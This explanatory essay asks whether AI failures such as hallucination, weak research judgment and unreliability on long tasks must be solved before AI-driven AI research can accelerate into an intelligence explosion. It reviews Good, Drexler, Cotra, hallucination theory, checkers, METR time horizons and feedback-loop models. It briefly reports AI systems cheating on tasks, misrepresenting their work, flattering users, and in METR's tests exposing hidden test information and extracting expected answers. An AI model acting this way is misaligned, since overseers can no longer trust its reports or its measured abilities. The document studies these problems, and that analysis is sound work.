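# Must AI's Failures Be Fully Solved Before an Intelligence Explosion Becomes Possible?

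## The question and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid growth in AI capability, driven by AI's own contribution to AI research. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the research, creating a feedback loop. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, mostly as a thought experiment. AI systems now do a large part of the work at the companies that build them, and the discussion has turned to what these systems can and cannot do. They still invent facts, judge poorly which experiments are worth running, and lose track of what they are doing on long tasks. If a system with these flaws writes most of the code for its successor, do the flaws hold back progress, or does research advance despite them?

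At the AI company Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision was much lower, but it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The same article reports that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at the company can solve in hours or days. OpenAI had earlier warned scientists that GPT-5 could invent plausible-looking citations, mechanisms or proofs.

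A failure mode is a recurring kind of error, such as inventing citations. Developers have solved a failure mode when it no longer occurs at a rate that matters, even on new kinds of task. They have patched it when they can reduce it, catch it or work around it, but its cause remains. Suppose a program looks up every reference that a model produces and deletes the ones that do not exist. Readers no longer see invented references, but the model still invents them as often as before, and the problem returns when someone asks for a kind of fact that no database covers. Much of the dispute is about whether such patches are enough for an intelligence explosion to become possible.

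### Good's argument

The classic account of an intelligence explosion is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, spells out a step that Good left implicit. The first machine designs a second and the second designs a third, each better at design than the last.

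Good's definition describes a machine that outdoes every person at "all" intellectual activities. These include checking a reference, judging whether an experiment is worth running, and following a plan for months, so by definition the machine has none of the failures in dispute. Anyone who pictures the explosion in Good's way will naturally suppose that the failures must be solved first.

That does not follow from what he wrote. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, but his argument does not rule out an explosion without one. It also relies only on the machine's ability to design machines, not on its superiority at law or medicine. Good knew that real machines had uneven strengths. In a line quoted on the website organism.earth, he said that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people had it in imagination. His definition of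 an ultraintelligent machine does not cover the period in which that is still true.

The word "unquestionably" is also open to doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even full automation of AI research may not cause an explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some necessary input runs short. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, a much stricter sense than the usual one. So Good's premise may not be enough for an explosion, even if it also includes more than an explosion needs.

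The process later acquired a second name, recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s on "seed AI", a system that improves its own capacity to improve as well as its performance at particular tasks. Its meaning now varies. Ord applies the term to everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it, including cases where the gains soon stop, while others reserve it for full automation. The word "self" can mislead, because the improvement can come from a combination of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, with no program rewriting its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

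### From every intellectual activity to AI research alone

K. Eric Drexler had built a long argument on that last point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report divides AI development into tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely coupled, and "none requires universal competence". A collection of specialised tools could take them over one at a time, each tool speeding up the work that produces the next. In an earlier talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described the result as a technology base that advances "at AI speed" and said that this could come about incrementally. Such a process might produce a general agent of Good's kind, but it does not require one as a component.

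In 2019, Drexler expected that fundamental innovations, and the definition of new spaces to search, would depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he added that automating even fairly narrow kinds of search and discovery could greatly speed up the implementation and testing of human ideas. On his account, then, research could accelerate greatly even if AI had weak research judgment (skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort). He said much less about how far the acceleration could go while that weakness remained. He described recursive improvement as "asymptotic", meaning that the process approaches it as automation becomes complete.

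The systems that now write code at AI companies are general language models that each do many different jobs, rather than the many narrow tools Drexler imagined. This makes partial automation easier to reach, since nobody has to build a new tool for every task, but it also means one flaw can appear in many places at once. A model that tends to overstate its results may do so both when it writes code and when it reports on an experiment.

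Ajeya Cotra made a related argument about timing on Planned Obsolescence in the GPT-4 era. She thought popular accounts of the explosion were too all-or-nothing, with people doing all the AI research until someone builds a superintelligence, which then does all of it. Researchers were already delegating small jobs to language models, and one she knew had put off his coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down. If such help makes the next generation of models a little easier to build, that generation can take on harder jobs, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Progress could speed up a great deal before any system surpasses people at everything. Cotra acknowledged that her evidence was anecdotal, and her argument depends on the cycle continuing without "hitting any fundamental blockers". Those who think the remaining failures will stop the loop are in effect claiming that one of them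 is such a blocker.

In 2026 Cotra wrote about the subject again on Planned Obsolescence and proposed three milestones, each defined by what would happen if a field lost its human workers.

- *Adequacy* arrives when the machines left behind could make some progress, however slow. No major sector of the economy has ever reached it. Tractors without farmers grow nothing.
- *Parity* arrives when losing the AI systems would slow the field more than losing all the people would.
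- *Supremacy* arrives when removing the people would raise output, as it does in chess, where a human partner is now a burden to the computer.

She thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy. She guessed that teams of AI agents left alone at an AI company would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later, and she thought parity would "massively accelerate" AI progress. She thought people would likely still be better than AI at many important subtasks at parity, so the acceleration would begin while AI still had serious weaknesses. She expected supremacy to follow within about a year. Her dates are guesses, and her claim about subtasks depends on people being there to do them.

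Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a premise less demanding than Good's but more demanding than Cotra's. It considers what would happen once AI could carry out every task in AI research, from framing the question to testing the finished system. Such a system could be hopeless at running a hospital, but it would have to be able to judge experiments, because that is part of the research. Someone who accepts only this premise can dismiss many of AI's failures as irrelevant and still hold that the ones that matter to research have to be overcome.

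### What AI research consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, over and over, until the model does well at tasks such as predicting text or solving problems. Developers improve models by spending more computing power and data on that process or by finding better methods. The search for better methods is the part that AI can speed up most directly, since it needs no new factories. Its main steps are these:

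| Step | What it involves | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Forming hypotheses and choosing which ones deserve computing power | A plausible proposal that leads nowhere |
| Code | Writing and debugging the programs for an experiment or a training run | A bug, or a test that passes for the wrong reason |
| Experiments | Trying a change, usually at small scale, and interpreting the outcome | A misread result |
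| Training runs | Producing a new model with a large amount of computing power | A fault that wastes weeks of work |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the new model can do | A score that overstates its ability |

In practice the steps overlap, and most ideas never reach a full training run, which can take three months or more. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of employee who share the work at most leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprises and set priorities, while research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments and fix what breaks. By the time of the workshop, AI had been most useful in the engineering, but companies were also using it for less obvious tasks. Models graded other models' answers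 and filtered their training data, and one employee of a leading company had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels, rising from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They knew of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the two lower levels but none for the two upper ones. Errors at some levels also take longer to notice. A program that doesn't run can be spotted in seconds, while a bad choice of research direction may not look bad for months. The number of errors an AI system makes is therefore a poor guide to how serious they are, unless it is clear at which level they occur.

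AI systems' errors are very unevenly spread. A system has uneven capability, or jaggedness, when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure this. It takes a model's score on a task, subtracts the human average, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores vary. The jaggedness index is the spread of these results across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition, roughly the top 3% of a group of experts. On a set of visual puzzles it scores 1.02 below, in about the bottom 16%. With these two tasks, the index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91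 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had improved a little at the mathematics and a great deal at the puzzles.

Two tasks prove very little, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. Still, the example shows how a weakness can shrink from one generation of models to the next. Such an index doesn't measure whether the remaining weaknesses matter for AI research. A model can become smoother on average while remaining poor at the one task a research programme depends on, or stay very jagged with all of its weak points outside AI research.

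### Three questions that people run together

"Must the failures be solved first?" can mean at least three things. One is that they must be solved before AI can speed up AI research at all. That much speedup requires little, because an assistant that makes mistakes still helps if it saves its users more time than those mistakes waste. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that some version of this feedback loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own systems have made their research faster, though how much faster is disputed.

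It can also mean that the failures must be solved before AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of computing power. This is much harder to achieve, and greater use of AI does not by itself show that it is under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the transition at the point where the loop of AI improving AI becomes strong enough to amplify itself, which need not happen at any particular level of intelligence. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was still too weak, though it seemed to be getting stronger. A failure that is only a nuisance to today's researchers could matter a great deal here, because nobody would be adding more people to make up for it.

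Or it can mean that they must be solved before AI becomes dangerous, which could happen without an explosion. Ord argues that even a partial acceleration would probably speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than it would speed up safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's response. An explosion also might not bring danger right away. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed over whether systems able to automate AI research would be good at much else. If they weren't, an explosion inside a company might have little effect outside it for a while.

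Whether a flaw must be fixed can depend on whether the concern is faster research, a self-sustaining loop, or safety. If a system misrepresents its results, researchers who check everything it reports may still work faster with it than without it. Whether a self-sustaining loop could tolerate the flaw depends on how much of the checking machines can do. For safety, it is about the worst flaw a system could have, because the people in charge rely on those reports to know what the system is doing.

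There are three main positions in the dispute. One is that an AI that is strong in some research skills, with patches for the rest, can speed up progress enough to remove the remaining obstacles. Chan and colleagues lean this way. They judge that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they admit that the evidence is indirect.

The opposing position is that the unsolved failures will stop the loop, or at least slow it to a manageable pace, because overall progress will come to depend on the work that AI does badly. Steve Newman took a milder form of this position in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new. He expected the mixture of shallow and deep problems in AI research, and outside limits such as the supply of computing power, to weaken AI's effect on its own development and stretch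 the transition over years or even decades.

Others hold that the data do not yet settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and no clear understanding of which data would measure the loop. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle it either, because each side can explain evidence against its view. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected slow progress could attribute this to a limit on general intelligence, and those who expected fast progress to a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed.

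## How an unreliable system can produce reliable work

Hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as confidently as facts, is a good test case for the dispute over patches. Researchers understand fairly well why it happens, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much a patch can help.

### Why language models make things up

Developers build a language model in two main stages, both of which can reward it for making things up. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it so that its answers score well with people or automatic graders.

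*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses legal briefs to explain how pretraining leads models to make things up. Lawyers' briefs cite real cases, and lawyers don't interrupt them to admit that they don't know the case law. When a model doesn't know the precedents, an invented case with a plausible name, court and year is closer to a real brief than "I don't know" is, so training strengthens whatever in the model produces the invented case. Telling the model to admit ignorance may not help, because it may go on writing like a lawyer who knows the cases.

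Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the effect of pretraining a mathematical form. They compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge: accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. If this judge often goes wrong, the model must often write falsehoods. In symbols,

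error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

The judge here faces an even mix of valid statements and errors. V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. For a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates, it is only 1/364. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities stray from how often things are true. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

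No pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so a model can know only the birthdays it has read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates the share never seen, a method Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The result holds even if the training data contain no mistakes. Two of the researchers had already proved a version of the result for a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

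Despite that title, some systems need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can with a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent an answer. Their theorem covers models before post-training, which could in principle teach them not to answer when they are unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training often teaches models to guess rather than admit uncertainty, because of how they are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its ignorance, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't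 know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Yudkowsky and Soares were less hopeful about post-training. They wrote in mid-2025 that training models to satisfy users had taught the models to flatter but had not stopped them from hallucinating, and that nobody knew how hard the problem would be to fix.

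### How often models do it now

Models have improved a great deal since then, at least on one demanding test. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The scoring is designed to measure both how much a model knows and how well it judges its own knowledge.

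In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and about 24% wrongly, for a net score of 43. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 still answered 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly, for a net score of 67.

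Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of more than 50%. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%. A model can keep this rate low, however little it knows, by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

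A 12% rate of wrong answers on deliberately hard questions doesn't imply the same rate on everyday ones. But hallucination is still too common to be considered solved.

### How errors build up, and what a checker does

Research involves many steps that depend on one another, so even a low error rate seems likely to ruin the result. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking many actions with software tools) seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

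The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the whole job and that nobody notices it. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps, nearly all of them correctly, undetected errors fall from 1% of steps to about 0.1%. The chance of completing 100 steps without one then rises from 37% to about 90%, even though the model is as error-prone as before. The model has to redo only about one step in a hundred, but every step has to be checked.

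A checker that catches nine errors in ten does so well here because the model is usually right. But most new research ideas are wrong. For example, an AI system might make 10,000 proposals for improving a training method, of which 100 would work, and a checker might accept all 100 along with some of the bad ones.

| Share of bad proposals that the checker passes | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
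|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Suppose 1% of a model's proposals are good, and a checker accepts all of those but rejects 95% of the bad ones. Five in six of the accepted proposals will still be bad. A company could improve either the model or the checker. If 10% of the model's proposals were good, 69% of those the same checker accepted would be good. If instead the checker improved until it accepted only 0.5% of bad proposals, the figure would be 67%. So a better checker can raise the quality of accepted proposals enough to make up for the model's poor judgment. But it can't supply good ideas the model never had, and the better model would produce ten times as many good ideas.

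### Tests, repeated attempts and second opinions

Code is usually checked with automatic tests, which run quickly and can catch a broken program before anyone builds on it. But a program can pass the tests and still fall short of what people wanted. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions.

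A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model exposed information about the hidden tests in one task and extracted the expected answer in another. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. The arithmetic above used a fixed error rate for the checker, but a model that is good at finding gaps in a test raises that rate. Tests that pass 0.1% of honest mistakes may pass far more of the faulty work from a model looking for a way round them.

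Another patch is to let the model try again. If each attempt has an even chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, though something still has to identify which one. But attempts at the same task are often far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited retries and a perfect checker, it would have gone from completing about half of the tasks to completing about two-thirds. METR normally runs each task six times, so GPT-5 might solve a few of the "always failed" tasks if given a hundred attempts, but that would be expensive.

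Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show why repetition catches some errors more easily than others. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of one of the researchers, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. More attempts probably wouldn't produce the right date, but the disagreement shows that the model is guessing. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten attempts the model always answered two or three. A vote among those ten answers would have produced a wrong number with some agreement behind it.

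A second opinion from another model has the same weakness when both models fail in the same way. Suppose two reviewers each pass 5% of bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of bad proposals get past both, and the share of accepted proposals that are good rises from 17% to 80% in the example above. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 17%. Models from different companies can fail on the same task. Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds, with answers as high as seven, probably because language models process text in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of single letters. Another of DeepSeek's models, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the answer right. R1 was useful as a second opinion because it used a different method, even though the same company had built it.

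People can also provide a different method of checking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. But the whole evaluation of a model usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has limited capacity and does not evaluate every release.

### The best case: a proof that a computer can check

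In mathematics, a checker can be nearly perfect. Proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for an ordinary computer program to verify every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

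Without a checker, nobody would have had reason to trust the proof. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being sound. Lean makes that calculation irrelevant. A wrong step anywhere causes the check to fail, and Claude can then go back and repair it, so none of its mistakes could remain in the finished proof.

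This case was unusually favourable for several reasons. For more than 160 years, mathematicians had known exactly what statement they wanted to prove, so there was little risk of proving a slightly different one. The checker was a conventional program that applies the rules of logic and shares none of a language model's weaknesses. Computers could do the checking for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to have people read millions of lines. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the way, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

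Little of AI research looks like this. Formal proof can establish that a program meets an exact specification, but not that a new training method will produce a more capable model, because that depends on how the model turns out. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out, and cheaper experiments are less accurate. A trial on a small model is fairly cheap, but some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. A full training run is far more trustworthy, but it takes months, so no company could screen 10,000 proposals that way.

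Other goals are hard to check because nobody can specify them precisely enough. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of the six had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. METR likewise found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In cases like these, people with good judgment check the work, and an automated research programme would need to replace that judgment.

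Developers can make some tasks easier to check. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal work in which a panel of three judges grades each document, and a document that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This broadly resembles the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It works because the judges can compare each document with its sources, but a proposal for a new line of research has no such sources.

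### Succeeding half the time and succeeding four times in five

METR's time horizons roughly measure how unreliable current AI systems are. METR measures or estimates how long each task in a large set takes a human expert, then has AI agents attempt the tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%. Both horizons measure the difficulty of the work by how long it takes a human, not by how long the AI spends on it.

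The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of about five and a half. In February 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

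The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are weak evidence that reliability is falling behind, because they come from different versions of METR's task set and the longer horizons are very uncertain. A commenter in *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong discussion, was puzzled that a gap between the two horizons had opened in recent models after years in which they had moved together. By March, METR had corrected a mistake in its analysis, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November, using tasks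 that take people far longer than the earlier ones did.

Two re-analyses from autumn 2026 suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, though difficulty rises steadily outside that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this range, where a small change in ability can correspond to a large change in the horizon. The ratio between two horizons is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would have to improve to close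 the gap.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the measured horizons are much too long to describe real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own AI use with estimates based on METR's data. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, as METR itself says, so a large difference is plausible. Its exact size is less certain, because Naam's estimates convert scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, and because some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the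 tasks at every length were impossible, no system could reach 80% success. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, since a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

The gap's effect on research depends on whether failures are detected. A project might consist of ten tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. Without a checker, a system that succeeds at 80% of such tasks has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and a system that succeeds at 50% has a chance of one in a thousand. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, both finish the project, after an average of about 12 or 13 attempts for the better system and 20 for the other. When an attempt takes minutes, the difference hardly matters. If each attempt were a three-month training run, repeats would add more than seven months for the better system and two and a half years for the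 other.

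## What the feedback loop requires of an AI system

Checking an AI system's work and redoing what it gets wrong take time and computing power. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating despite this extra work depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback and derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed.

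### Three links in a loop

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. Higher efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. The better model adds to the company's research effort, which also includes its human researchers and the computing power it uses for experiments. More research effort leads to further gains in efficiency, which start the loop again.

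Economists measure the strength of each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The condition uses three quantities of this kind:

- The *capability response* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
- The *effort response* is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%.
- The *return to research* is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1% growth in research effort can support at a steady pace.

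Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so research effort usually has to grow for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate. If the return to research is 1, effort has to rise by 1% for every 1% rise in efficiency. If the return is 0.5, effort has to rise by 2%. Progress speeds up if the feedback loop increases effort by more than this, and slows down if it increases effort by less.

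Suppose the capability response is 2 and the effort response is 0.4. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency then raises capability by 2%, which raises research effort by 0.8%. If the return to research is 1, holding the pace takes 1% more effort, so progress slows. If the return is 1.5, holding the pace takes only 0.67% more, so progress accelerates. The general condition for acceleration is

return to research × effort response × capability response > 1

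In the example, the product is 0.8 when progress slows and 1.2 when it accelerates.

A little algebra gives the same result. Let λ be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when research effort rises by 1%, and φ the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency is already 1% higher. Write e for the effort response and c for the capability response. A 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of discovery by φ + λec per cent. Since efficiency itself is now 1% higher, its growth rate goes up only if that sum is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as

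λ/(1 − φ) × e × c > 1

where λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, and steady progress has taken ever more researchers.

The condition applies to one moment. All three quantities can change as AI improves, so a loop could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Progress can still be fast when the product is below 1, because AI companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, and the condition excludes that growth by design.

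### Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient

The condition depends on how much total research effort rises as AI improves, given a fixed number of human researchers. It doesn't require AI to be generally competent or to do all of the research, and total effort could rise a lot even while people still do some of the work.

Nor does full automation guarantee acceleration, since the condition depends on how much the next improvement would add.

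Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows this with a toy model in which AI already does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

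| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research is fully automated in both rows. In the accelerating row, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, though possibly only after enormous gains.

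Eth and Davidson use a number, r, for how many times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research done on it doubles. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates. To estimate r, they relied largely on studies by Epoch AI that compared growth in efficiency with growth in research. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. These studies missed some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a model after training, so Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

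Later estimates have not settled whether the true value is above or below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimate for language models was 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Their range for image recognition was 0.73 to 2.09. But they had little faith in the data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they point out that counts of papers or of a company's staff miss research done elsewhere, and that the figures for software progress are averages that assume a constant rate.

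The number r plays the same role as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Eth and Davidson need no other term because, when AI does all the research, making the software twice as good doubles the research effort, so the effort response and the capability response multiply to 1. While people still do part of the work, the same improvement would usually raise total research effort by less.

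AI software could improve quickly even if the feedback loop fizzled. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but the software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year.

An explosion may also be possible without full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which people always do some of the tasks, but a shrinking share. Progress can accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency at the tasks it has taken over grows fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. This figure depends on the ranges the author chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

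### Where a failure enters the loop

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a closely related condition with a separate term for work that goes to waste. Its central quantity is a "reproduction number", much like the number of people whom each infected person infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement in AI grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, they fade. The formula is

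reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research if none of the gain were lost during development. The share of this potential gain that remains after development is χ, a number between 0 and 1. The rate at which further progress gets harder is σ.

Failures can lower χ. If a better model produces many more experiments but most of the extra ones fail evaluation, little of its potential gain reaches the next model. Human involvement need not lower χ much if people can evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system may do worse if its results are bad.

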